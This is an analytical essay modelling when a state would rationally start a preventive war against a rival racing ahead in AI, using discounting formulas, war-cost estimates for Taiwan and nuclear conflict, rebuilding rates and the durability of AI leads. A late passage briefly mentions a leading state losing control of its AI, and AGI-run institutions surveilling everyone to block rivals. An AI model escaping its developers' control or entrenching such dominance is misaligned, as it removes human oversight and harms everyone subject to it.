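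(Deaths belong partly in k as well. Someone who dies in the war misses the whole post-AI future, which may include a much longer life. A government that cares about its present citizens as individuals, and doesn't just add up national wealth, would count this as a permanent loss for each of them.)

### A formula for k

Let x be the chance that the war prevents the post-AI future for good, n the number of years by which it otherwise delays that future, and ρ (rho) the yearly discount rate. A future that starts n years late is worth e^(−ρn) times as much as the same future on time, and it has a 1−x chance of arriving at all. What survives the war is the product of the two, so

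k = 1 − (1−x)e^(−ρn)

Suppose the chance of permanent loss is 1 percent, the delay is ten years and the discount rate is 2 percent. The delay reduces the future to 82 percent of its value, and the chance of permanent loss reduces it further to 81 percent, so k is about 0.19, nearly all of it from the delay.

In the earlier example, where A had a 60 percent chance of winning and expected 30 percent of the future in peacetime, a richer future made A more peaceful only if k was above 0.5. With these values of x and ρ, the war would have to delay the future by about 34 years for k to reach 0.5. If the delay were ten years, the chance of permanent loss would have to be 39 percent.

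The formula assumes that a delayed future is as good as one that arrives on time. If the war also made that future permanently a tenth smaller, k would rise from 0.19 to 0.27. But a delay could also do some good. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that very fast progress would force governments to make momentous decisions before they had time to understand them. If ten more years raised the chance that AI turns out well from 50 to 61 percent, that would offset the whole loss from waiting at a 2 percent discount rate. A war seems a poor way to gain that time, though, since two countries that have just fought each other would probably rush to rearm.

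### How patience changes the answer

The table shows k for a ten-year delay at several discount rates. The last column gives the delay equivalent to one percentage point of permanent loss.

| Discount rate | k if x is 1 percent | k if x is 20 percent | Delay as costly as one point of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 | No delay is long enough |
| 0.1 percent | 0.02 | 0.21 | 10 years |
| 1 percent | 0.10 | 0.28 | 1 year |
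| 2 percent | 0.19 | 0.35 | 6 months |
| 5 percent | 0.40 | 0.51 | 10 weeks |
| 7 percent | 0.51 | 0.60 | 7 weeks |

At a 7 percent discount rate, a ten-year delay is almost enough by itself to push k past 0.5. When the discount rate is near zero, delay barely matters and k is close to x.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument about the patient end of this table in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimates that every second of delay in settling other star systems loses more than ten trillion potential lives, even counting only biological humans. But he concludes that reducing the risk of permanent failure matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can change the date of settlement by years or decades at most. He estimates that reducing that risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. If the future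 lasts a billion years and every year counts equally, ten million years are 1 percent of it.

(Many later writers use the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss of that future instead of its delay, as EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out.)

By the formula above, Bostrom's conclusion can survive only a little discounting, though he says it could survive some. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent a year, one percentage point of permanent loss is as bad as a ten-year delay, so the two are already comparable for the delays a war might cause. At 2 percent, delay matters far more than he suggests.

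His argument sounds like a strong reason to keep the peace, but for A's government it isn't. Bostrom is addressing utilitarians, who want the most good for everyone and don't mind which country provides it. From their point of view, a war that merely moves the future from B's hands to A's gains nothing, so even a 1 percent chance of losing it is decisive. A's government does mind. If it didn't discount at all and put x at 1 percent, its k would be 0.01, and it would attack once F exceeded about 8. The chance of permanent loss would have to pass 50 percent before a richer future made it more peaceful. (The cautious leaders described earlier, for whom ruin is much worse than its effect on the average, would stop well short of that.)

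Patience pushes a risk-neutral A towards war both by making F larger and by lowering the threshold F must exceed for A to attack. Suppose the post-AI future would give A and B a combined benefit each year, forever, equal to the value of the strait, and that a war would delay this future by ten years and carry a 1 percent chance of losing it. At a discount rate of 2 percent, F is 50 and the threshold is 13, so A attacks. At 5 percent, F is 20 and the threshold is 40, so A does not attack.

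### A war over Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China over the island would cost about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 percent of world output. That would be a larger loss than the financial crisis of 2007–09 or the Covid pandemic caused.

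| | Fall in output in the first year |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40 percent (assumed from other modern wars) |
| South Korea | 23 percent |
| Japan | 14.7 percent |
| China | 11 percent |
| European Union | 10.9 percent |
| India | 8 percent |
| United States | 6.6 percent |
| United Kingdom | 6.1 percent |
| World | 9.6 percent |

The estimate combines lost chips, lost trade and a financial shock. Without Taiwan, the world would lose 62 percent of its capacity for the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculating in phones and data centres. Bloomberg Economics assumes that factories can't work around a missing chip, so output falls by the same percentage as the chip supply. With export controls and blocked shipping added, production of advanced electronics outside China falls by 75 percent. Trade between the United States and China stops.

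These strong assumptions could be wrong in either direction. Companies might have stockpiled chips, which would reduce the loss. If every industry that depends on chips stopped, the loss would exceed 15 percent of world output. The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* gives an earlier Bloomberg Economics figure of around $10 trillion, or 10 percent of world output, but this is hardly independent confirmation, because the same organisation produced both estimates.

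This loss is large, but it is mostly a present one. If world output stayed constant forever, its present value at a 2 percent discount rate would be 50 years of output, so losing 9.6 percent of a single year's output would destroy only 0.2 percent of the total. The damage to the future depends on how long the war would delay AI, which Bloomberg Economics doesn't estimate. It does warn that American investment relies heavily on optimism about AI, and that a crash could add to the losses.

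Its scenarios give some idea of how the delay could vary. If Taiwan's plants survived a blockade intact but idle, exports might take months to restart. Many military targets are close to the plants, so some damage might be unavoidable in a war. Cyberattacks could cut off the plants' power or water, and engineers might refuse to come to work during a siege. At a 2 percent discount rate, a six-month delay to the post-AI future would destroy 1 percent of its value, and a five-year delay would destroy 9.5 percent.

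Even the smaller of these could outweigh the first-year loss. If the post-AI future is worth a hundred years of the world's present output, a six-month delay costs about a year's output, or ten times the loss in the table. A five-year delay costs about a hundred times that loss. Newspaper estimates of war costs are therefore a poor guide to k.

Still, both values of k are far below 0.5. If a war over Taiwan remained as limited as the one Bloomberg Economics describes, the prospect of losing part of the future would probably not deter the risk-neutral A of the earlier example. But Bloomberg Economics assumes that the fighting stays within the Asia-Pacific, that neither power strikes the other's homeland and that nobody uses nuclear weapons, and it considers the risk of escalation significant. A's plan to bomb B's data centres would immediately violate the assumption about homeland strikes.

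### A nuclear war

A nuclear war would kill many people at once, but the largest estimates of its damage come from the aftermath. If enough soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, where no rain washes it out, it blocks sunlight for years and crops fail. The review *Extinction of the human species* cites estimates that more than 2 billion people could die, mostly from starvation, after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. It contrasts these estimates with work by Reisner and colleagues, who expect less soot and milder effects.

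The famine estimates pessimistically assume that countries stop exporting food, and the larger one also assumes that 4,400 warheads hit urban targets. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent assessment requested by the US Congress, considers at most 2,000 warheads in its scenarios. It also criticises studies that assume a country would use its entire arsenal, because using about half seems more likely.

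The committee did no modelling of its own and didn't say how bad each scenario would be. It mainly explained why nobody can be sure. The damage depends on which targets burn, how much soot the fires make, how high it rises, how far the climate cools, and how crops and people respond, and each step adds uncertainty. Modern cities may also burn differently from those that burned in past wars. The study left out radioactive fallout, so its caution about the climate is no reassurance about nuclear war as a whole.

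*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that studies largely agree that the world would cool substantially if a lot of soot reached the upper atmosphere, and disagree mainly about whether it would get there. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have generally doubted it. Ross sides with the universities and stresses that the weapons laboratories stand to gain from a more aggressive nuclear policy. That is a reason to check the laboratories' work carefully, but it doesn't show that they model fires wrongly, and disarmament campaigners have a stake in the answer too. Better fire experiments and comparisons between models, both of which the National Academies recommend, would be more useful than weighing motives. Ross expects a United Nations panel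 to report in 2027.

A's leaders can't wait for scientists to agree on k, but a risk-neutral government needs only its average estimate, as with q. If it thinks there is an even chance that k is 0.2 or 0.9, it should use 0.55, which is above the turning point in the example. Edward Teller, the nuclear physicist who argued with the astronomer Carl Sagan about nuclear winter in the 1980s, said there were too many uncertainties to know how a war would change the climate. He may have been right, but that uncertainty doesn't show that k is small.

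Sagan's argument matters even if A could disarm B completely. He reasoned that smoke from the enemy's burning cities could threaten the attacker's own survival, which scientists now call "self-assured destruction". Certain victory means that q is 1 in the attack rule. If A expects 30 percent of the future in peace, the turning point then rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Winning without retaliation would therefore make A more willing to attack, but a war that destroyed more than 70 percent of the future would still be a mistake at any level of F.

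*Extinction of the human species* considers nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly. But humanity could survive and eventually build advanced AI without A having any part in it, so x is larger for A than for the human race. The delay could also be long. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, cite simulations in which the ozone layer takes about 12 years to recover even from a regional war, and the National Academies note that the oceans might stay colder for decades after the smoke clears. With a 12-year delay and a 2 percent discount rate, k exceeds 0.5 once A's chance of permanently losing its place in the future passes about 36 percent. A chance that high doesn't seem far-fetched for a country hit by hundreds of warheads.

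### Who bears the loss

A government may care much less about destruction in other countries. In the Bloomberg Economics scenario, the two main belligerents, the United States and China, would lose about $4 trillion between them, based on annual output of roughly $30 trillion and $20 trillion. Other countries would bear the remaining three fifths of the cost. South Korea would lose more than three times as large a share of its output as the United States.

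The attack rule ignores such losses, since F is only the future that A and B would divide. Suppose a war would destroy half of the whole world's future but only a quarter of what A and B would share. If A's leaders counted the whole world's loss, k would be 0.5 and they would never attack. If they counted only the quarter, they would attack once F exceeded 16. Some of the damage abroad would also hurt A, because A trades with the countries that suffer it. Soot would be even harder for A to escape, since it spreads around the world whichever cities burn.

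Later generations, like foreigners, have no say in the decision to go to war. Xu and colleagues estimate that a regional war that put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere would damage the ozone layer and cause between 5,300 and 9,800 extra skin cancer deaths in the first 10 to 15 years. They estimate up to 75,000 over the following century, because a few years of stronger sunlight raise a person's risk for life. At a 5 percent discount rate, a death in fifty years counts for about a twelfth of a death today.

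These numbers are small beside the famine estimates, and they rest on simulations in which the soot does reach the stratosphere. (After a war between the United States and Russia that produced 150 million tonnes, Xu and colleagues expect up to 17,000 fewer deaths from skin cancer over the century, because the soot itself would block so much sunlight. They hold the population at its level in 2000 and leave out everyone who would die from the war or from hunger.)

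But a government that ignores future people can still care about the future. Bostrom argues that people who care more about those already alive than about everyone who might ever live have a reason to want advanced technology quickly, since the living can benefit only if it arrives before they die. If one in a hundred of A's citizens dies each year, a ten-year delay would make almost a tenth of them miss the post-AI future. These deaths have about the same effect as a discount rate of 1 percent. A government that considers only its present citizens might therefore care a great deal about a war that delays new medicines by ten years, but little about skin cancer in eighty years.

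Leaders may also overlook losses that nobody has reported to them. Ross reports that the Pentagon's assessments of nuclear strikes have covered only the immediate military effects, such as blast and local fallout. Rendall and colleagues, who consider the eventual failure of deterrence almost certain, add that the long absence of nuclear war has led governments to behave as if it would never fail. If A's generals also count only immediate effects, the k they report will be too low, even if they measure those effects correctly.

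## Automated forces, fast rebuilding and the price of war

The attack rule includes two costs of war, the fixed cost c and the destroyed share k, and advanced AI might reduce both. If machines replaced soldiers, A would lose fewer lives and c would fall. If an automated economy could rebuild in a few years instead of decades, the same bombs would delay the post-AI future less and k would fall.

A lower c matters most when the future is only moderately rich. In the first worked example, war cost A twice the value of the strait, and A attacked once F passed 10. If automation cut that cost to half the value of the strait, A would attack once F passed 3.75. But when F is 100, A already gains 21.6 more from war than from peace, so saving 1.5 hardly matters. The turning point for k doesn't depend on c. If a war would destroy more than half of the future, A should keep the peace even if c were zero.

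### Whether fewer casualties make force more popular

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, reviews research showing that American presidents, security officials and the public are all more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. The risk to lives seems to matter more than the money. In 2019 Iran shot down an American navy drone worth $130 million. President Trump said it made "a big, big difference" that nobody had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike.

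Researchers test this with survey experiments, in which different groups read the same story with one detail changed. Walsh and Schulzke ran a series of these with Americans for *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* and concluded that drones have "important but nuanced effects" on support for using force. McDonald and Walsh (2021) think the usual finding may be overstated. Leaders may choose drones for the conflicts where ground troops would be in most danger, so people who read that the government is sending drones may also be guessing what kind of conflict it is. Lin-Greenberg also mentions studies in which the public cares more about a war's aim and chance of success than about casualties.

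The experiments also describe small operations. In an early one, which Walsh described in The American Prospect, 1,248 Americans read an invented news story about planned strikes on terrorists. Unlike terrorists, B could bomb its attacker's power stations in return. So the surveys are reasonable evidence that casualty-free weapons make limited force more popular, but little evidence about whether voters in A would accept a war with a great power because robots would fight it.

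### What happens when a machine is shot down

Drones may make governments more willing to use force and less likely to retaliate when one is shot down. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Lin-Greenberg tested the difference with 28 people who had military experience, divided into seven teams. Each team had half an hour to plan a response to a crisis between two invented countries. In every game, a missile brought down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams read that it was a drone, and three that it was a plane whose crew of four had died.

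None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike. They proposed responses such as a protest at the United Nations, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. Some joked about sending the enemy a bill, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." The other three teams all recommended strikes, and two also wanted to send forces into enemy territory to bring back the bodies. Even these teams tried to keep the response small, and one chose to hit a single missile launcher from friendly airspace.

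Seven games is a small sample, but if the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams were always going to recommend strikes, there would have been only a 1 in 35 chance of all three being in the crewed group. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose among five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued.

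Lin-Greenberg gives two reasons for the restraint. Losing a machine causes little anger, and it leaves little need to weaken the enemy to prevent further losses. If A's drones destroyed B's data centres at night and killed almost nobody, B might feel little anger, and A's leaders could persuade themselves that B would respond mildly. But B would have lost something it considered vital to its future and would expect A to attack again, so it would still have reason to weaken A. Lin-Greenberg expects stronger retaliation when repeated drone losses seriously weaken a state's forces. He also reports another wargame in which players were more likely to shoot down drones because they expected no retaliation.

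Drones save lives only if they replace people whom the enemy could otherwise reach. By 2026 both armies in Ukraine were using drones in enormous numbers, and the war had still killed or wounded hundreds of thousands of soldiers. Drones watched the front and attacked anyone who moved near it, but infantry still had to hold the ground. A projection by Germany's Kiel Institute, published by the science news service idw, put Ukraine's losses from the war by 2026 at about $120 billion in output and almost $1 trillion in buildings, machines and infrastructure.

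### How long rebuilding takes

Suppose a war destroys a share d of a country's capital, meaning its factories, machines, power stations and buildings. What remains is 1−d, which then grows at a yearly rate g. After T years it has multiplied by e^(gT), so the country has as much capital as before the war when (1−d)e^(gT) = 1. Taking logarithms gives

T = ln(1/(1−d)) / g

A country that loses 90 percent of its capital has to grow tenfold to recover. At 3 percent a year, this takes about 77 years. If output doubles every year, the growth rate g is ln 2, or 0.69, and recovery takes about 3.3 years.

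| Share of capital destroyed | 3 percent growth | Doubling every three years | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 3.5 years | 6 months | 2 months |
| 50 percent | 23 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| 90 percent | 77 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |
| 99 percent | 154 years | 20 years | 6.6 years |

If the whole post-AI future arrives T years late, and the war carries no risk of losing it for good, the earlier formula for k becomes

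k = 1 − (1−d)^(ρ/g)

With a discount rate ρ of 2 percent, losing 90 percent of capital gives a k of 0.78 if output grows 3 percent a year, but only 0.06 if it doubles yearly. In the example where the turning point was 0.5, A would never attack at the slower rate, however rich the future, but at the faster rate it would attack once F passed about 9. So if A's leaders believe in very fast growth, they may see even terrible damage as a short delay.

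However, the fast rate applies only once the economy runs itself, and a preventive war would happen before that. If the war left the arrival of AGI unchanged, A would enter the boom with a tenth of its capital and reach every later level of wealth 3.3 years late. But a war that destroyed nine tenths of a country's factories and power stations would surely delay AGI as well, and that delay would add to the 3.3 years. Until AGI came, the country would recover at the slow rate in the table's second column.

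### Could output really double every year?

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates g from the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aircraft factory, for example, needs aluminium, and an aluminium smelter needs ore, electricity and machine tools. Binder assumes that AGI-controlled robots do all the work, and calculates how fast such an economy could grow if it used its output to build more of itself. By his calculation, output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years if he allows for construction time.

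Growth is slower today, he argues, because nobody can manufacture workers. Extra factories would stand empty, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Robots would remove that limit fairly cheaply. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks. Even an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

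Binder assumes no new technology, so his result doesn't depend on whether good ideas are getting harder to find. He also answers the objection that some jobs will resist automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for much faster growth, with a doubling every week. At that speed, a country that lost nine tenths of its capital could replace it in less than a month, though it is hard to imagine a war that destroyed so much and left the country's power lines and ports fit for such work.

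The argument is weakest at the beginning of the boom, as Binder partly concedes. There are few robots today, and the machine tools needed to build more are also scarce. He expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, then another two to double again. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds in *How fast could robot production scale up* that robot production now doubles about every three years on average. The group expects production to stay close to that trend until new factories open. One small component, the high-precision reducer (a type of gearbox), currently limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times present output. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise.

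These estimates are compatible because Binder calculates what a fully automated economy could do and Epoch AI describes the industry that would have to build it. A country recovering from a war would start closer to the industry Epoch AI describes, with part of it destroyed.

War damage is also uneven, whereas the formula assumes that a balanced mix survives. Bombs might spare half of the factories but destroy nine tenths of the power stations, leaving the factories idle. Increasing power generation tenfold would take more than six years, even at the speeds Binder expects from an undamaged economy. The formula implies that an economy that doubled yearly would replace the chip capacity lost in the Bloomberg Economics scenario for Taiwan (62 percent of the most advanced kind) in 1.4 years, but companies now need longer than that to build and equip one leading plant.

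### How countries have recovered

Past recoveries have often been faster than the table's 3 percent column suggests. Organski and Kugler tracked the power of winners, losers and neutral countries in 32 cases in *The Costs of Major Wars* (1977). The wars made little lasting difference to winners and neutrals. The losers fell behind at first, but the effects of defeat faded after 15 to 20 years, a pattern they called the "phoenix factor".

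Japan's cities recovered in about the same time. American bombers destroyed about half of the built-up area in the typical city they targeted. Davis and Weinstein compared the growth of 303 Japanese cities during and after the war, and found that the typical bombed city regained its former size relative to the others within 15 years. After adjusting for each city's prewar growth, they found that recovery was about three quarters complete by 1960 and complete by 1965. Even Hiroshima, where the bomb immediately killed about a fifth of the population, returned to its earlier trend. Government rebuilding subsidies contributed very little. In another paper, Davis and Weinstein found that cities typically regained even the industries they had lost.

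A city's relative size doesn't measure how the whole country was doing, however. If bombs had halved every city in Japan, no city would have lost any of its share. Also, in the cities with casualties, an average of 1 percent of the population died, so much of the recovery consisted of refugees coming home.

Other cases were less encouraging. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* reports research in which West German cities recovered much as Japan's did, while those in East Germany, with its planned economy, did not. *Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict* (2013) finds that all the countries that fought in the most severe wars since 1920 made up their population losses, but economic recovery varied, with the most developed countries rising "like a phoenix". Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of War*, use 150 years of data on 60 countries to estimate that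 an average war reduces output by close to 10 percent where the fighting takes place. (idw reported an estimate of 30 percent from an earlier stage of the same research.) Productivity also drops sharply, so the country gets less out of its remaining machines and workers. Monteiro (2025), in *Discussion of "The Price of War"*, notes that most earlier knowledge about the cost of war came from the Second World War or from Britain and the United States, and is therefore biased towards rich countries. That bias is less of a problem here, because a country close to building AGI would be rich.

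*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) compares how the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists and Allied bombing affected science departments in German universities. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output about four times as much as losing 10 percent of its buildings. Waldinger reports in an earlier version that bombed departments had recovered by 1961, while those that lost scientists still had not by 1980, partly because they hired weaker scientists afterwards. A war that killed or scattered A's engineers could therefore set A back for much longer than one that burned its laboratories. This might change after AGI, because A could keep copies of its AI systems in several places and would retain much of its expertise as long as one copy and enough chips survived.

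### Recovering is different from catching up

The bombed countries recovered quickly because they had many skilled people and few machines, so each new machine added a lot to output. If a country loses half of its capital and then grows at 10 percent a year while its neighbours grow at 3 percent, it regains its old level in about seven years and catches up with its neighbours in about ten.

An automated economy might have no such advantage. In Binder's calculation, output grows in proportion to the existing machines, so a country that lost half of them would grow at the same rate as before, from a lower starting point. If a war destroyed nine tenths of A's capital and none of B's, and both economies doubled every year, A would be back to its old size in 3.3 years, but B would by then be ten times larger than when the war began. Whether both grew 3 percent a year or 100 percent, the gap would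 stay at ten to one until limits such as land or energy slowed B down. Fast growth therefore makes the damage less serious if A wants wealth for its citizens, but not if it fears domination, as A's second adviser does.

This also weakens the case for bombing B. Binder points out that if production doubles yearly, a two-year head start means four times the production. To cancel B's lead by force, A would have to destroy three quarters of B's capital and lose none of its own. At 3 percent growth, destroying 6 percent would be enough.

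An early attack looks much more efficient. Destroying only a few laboratories and chip plants might delay the start of B's boom by a year, which would halve B's production at every later date while the boom lasted. But if A and B each lost a year in the fighting, a third country that stayed out of the war would double its production relative to both.

### Cheaper for the defender too

B can also use machines instead of soldiers. Suppose F is 20 and k is 0.1. If A's cost of war falls from 2 to 0.5, the chance of winning A needs to justify an attack drops from 47 to 39 percent. But if B's cheap missiles and drones reduce A's real chance from 60 to 35 percent, A should no longer attack. In a much richer future, where F is 100, the same fall in A's cost of war lowers the required chance only from 36 to 35 percent. So automation's effect on who would win matters far more than its effect on A's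 own losses.

B is also ahead in AI, so it would probably have the better machines. The ability to fight with the smaller losses described here would belong mostly to B, after it had grown stronger, while A would have to fight now with the army it has. This gives A's leaders another reason to fear the later bargain.

Cheaper war also leaves less room for mistakes in bargaining. In Fearon's $100 example, each person would settle for anything above $30 when fighting cost $20, but would insist on more than $45 if it cost only $5. A small misjudgement of the other side's strength could then rule out a deal.

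Automation may also weaken a restraint within A. Binder argues that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has helped keep governments accountable. A government with automated factories and an automated army could ignore people who opposed a war, as some rulers with oil revenue already ignore their citizens.

None of this protects A's cities from B's nuclear weapons. Suppose automated forces save A 1.5 times the value of the strait. A 5 percent chance of a nuclear reply cancels that saving if the reply would do A damage worth 30 times the value of the strait, and any government would surely value its cities at more than that. Fast growth would do little to reduce this loss, because the formula for rebuilding applies to factories and power stations, not to people who are killed.

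## How long an AI lead would last, and now-or-never reasoning

How long B would stay ahead matters as much to A as how far ahead B would get. If B reached AGI two years before A and A then caught up, A would have some bad years, but if A never caught up, it would be worse off for good.

### What permanence is worth

Let Y be what B's lead costs A each year, and suppose the lead erodes at a yearly rate h. At a discount rate of ρ, the total cost to A at today's value is

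Y / (ρ + h)

With ρ at 2 percent, A loses 50 times Y if B's lead is permanent, but only about 8 times Y if the lead erodes at 10 percent a year. A's average loss is the same if the lead instead has a 10 percent chance each year of vanishing altogether, for example because A steals B's best model.

| Lead erodes each year by | Half of it is gone after | Cost to A if ρ is 1 percent | 2 percent | 5 percent |
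|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 100Y | 50Y | 20Y |
| 1 percent | 69 years | 50Y | 33Y | 17Y |
| 10 percent | 7 years | 9.1Y | 8.3Y | 6.7Y |
| 35 percent | 2 years | 2.8Y | 2.7Y | 2.5Y |

A patient government has far more to fear from a rival's permanent lead than an impatient government does, but patience makes little difference if the lead halves every two years.

To see what this does to the attack rule, suppose that A would get half of the future if neither state pulled ahead, and that B's lead would at first cut A's share to a tenth. As the lead eroded, A's share would climb back towards half. Its average share over the whole discounted future would be

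s = 0.5 − 0.4 × ρ/(ρ + h)

The next table uses this s, a discount rate of 2 percent, and the numbers from the first worked example, where A has a 60 percent chance of winning and war costs A twice the value of the strait.

| Lead erodes each year by | A's share in peace (s) | A attacks once F passes (k = 0.1) | A never attacks if war destroys more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 5.5 | 83 percent of the future |
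| 1 percent | 0.23 | 7.8 | 61 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.43 | 22.5 | 28 percent |
| 35 percent | 0.48 | 39 | 20 percent |

These figures assume that A would keep everything it won. If the loser of the war, whichever side it was, also climbed back towards half at 10 percent a year, A would never attack when war destroyed more than 16 percent of the future. So the reward of prevention depends on forecasts of how long B's lead would last without a war and how long A's would last after one.

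### Why a lead might last

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from Bostrom. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his definition, which sets the threshold at "complete world domination".

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* series (2024), Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a lead in military technology can matter. In a ground war of 100 hours, the American-led coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks, although the two armies were about equal in size. He attributes the difference to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could give a similar advantage. If AI improves itself very quickly, he thinks "a lead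 of mere months could be decisive".

Aschenbrenner's claim about months depends on much faster progress than his claim about years. At a century of progress per decade, a six-month lead is worth only five years of technology. For it to be worth 20 years, progress would have to run at 40 times its normal speed. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome those too, by locating submarines, sending in swarms of tiny drones and building thousands of interceptors for every missile.

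A lead usually shrinks because followers can copy the leader. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes why some experts expect a lead in AI to grow instead. They expect that once AI does most AI research, the state with the best AI will also improve it fastest, so even a small gap will widen. That state would then develop weapons that can cheaply neutralise everyone else's defences, and use them, or the threat of them, to shut down all other AI programmes. A widening lead makes h negative in the formula. If the gap grew by 1 percent a year, it would cost A 100 times Y instead of 50.

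In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Tom Davidson suggests a peaceful way for a lead to widen. If A and B grew at the same steady rate, the ratio between their outputs would stay constant, but growth may speed up after AGI. Suppose B's output doubles in a year, then in six months, then in three, and so on, and A follows the same path six months behind. After a year and a half A has half of B's output, and about five months later it has a ninth. Davidson concludes that the leading country could come to produce over 99 percent of the world's output, but only if it tried hard to.

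Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Past regimes have depended on people, who die, change their minds or want power for themselves. An institution run by AI could store exact copies of its goals in many places and use error-correcting codes to keep them intact. It could regularly reset its AI systems to a tested state, or have many copies of them vote on difficult questions. If it already dominated the world economically and militarily, it would also have the resources to watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building rival institutions or powerful weapons.

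They claim only that this would be feasible, and they assume that AI can be made to reliably pursue its owner's goals. Their argument also starts from an institution that already dominates everyone else. It therefore gives A a reason to think B's dominance would last, but not that B's two-year lead would turn into dominance.

A government that discounts the future needn't care whether such an institution would last a century or a million years. At a discount rate of 2 percent, a lead that lasted a hundred years and then vanished would harm A 86 percent as much as a permanent one. At 0.1 percent, it would harm A less than a tenth as much, so the far longer periods that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider matter only to very patient leaders.

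### How leads wear off

According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024. The first decline is equivalent to the lead halving about every five months. At that rate, A's total loss from B's lead would be less than one year's Y.

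This is decent evidence that followers could catch up quickly at the time, but weak evidence about AGI. Gaps on a test shrink automatically as the best models approach full marks. More importantly, the figures end in early 2025, when people still did most AI research, and the theory of a widening lead is about what happens once they no longer do.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons for expecting followers to keep up even then. They doubt that any one improvement would be decisive. If AI advances through many small levels, B at level 30 might overpower A at level 15, but probably not A at level 29. A could also steal the finished model. Security specialists rate companies on a five-level scale, and a company at the top level could hold off a determined attack by a powerful state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to reach security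 level 2 or 3, and that no quick fix would get them to 4 or 5. A follower can also learn a lot from a rival's model by querying it through the ordinary paid service and training on the answers.

Aschenbrenner partly agrees, since he expects China to steal the key American methods unless the laboratories become much more secure. But theft could get harder when it mattered most. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* points out that if AI systems did all the research, there would be no employees to bribe or recruit. The commenter thinks a head start of years in an intelligence explosion would then definitely be enough to outgrow the world, and a few months might be enough, provided that other countries didn't attack or impose a strict embargo.

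B might also lose control of its own AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that nobody has a decisive advantage unless they can control the systems that provide it, and that a rapid intelligence explosion makes this harder. For A's leaders, this risk lowers the chance that B dominates A but not the chance that A loses its share, because an AI that escaped B's control would probably treat A no better than B would.

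The bottlenecks that might slow economic growth would also slow the work of turning inventions into weapons. Fearon adds that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm depends on thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another. Suppose B needs ten years to turn its inventions into weapons, and A catches up at 10 percent a year during that time. B's lead would then be worth about 30 percent of what it would have been worth if B could have used it immediately. If A weren't catching up, the lead would still be worth 82 percent after the delay.

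Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, note that for people who expect AGI to spread as earlier technologies did, the main uncertainty is how fast it will spread.

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, from 1945 to 1949, and Soviet spies in the American programme helped to end it. The United States could have tried to destroy the Soviet programme in that time but didn't. A head start becomes lasting control only if the leader can stop its rivals and decides to.

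### What nuclear weapons would still protect

Fearon answers Aschenbrenner most directly in an essay in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, which it usually had to do before. North Korea has 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. By the same reasoning, enormous wealth from AGI wouldn't enable B to conquer a nuclear-armed A. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The state that cares more about the outcome can hold out against a much stronger one.

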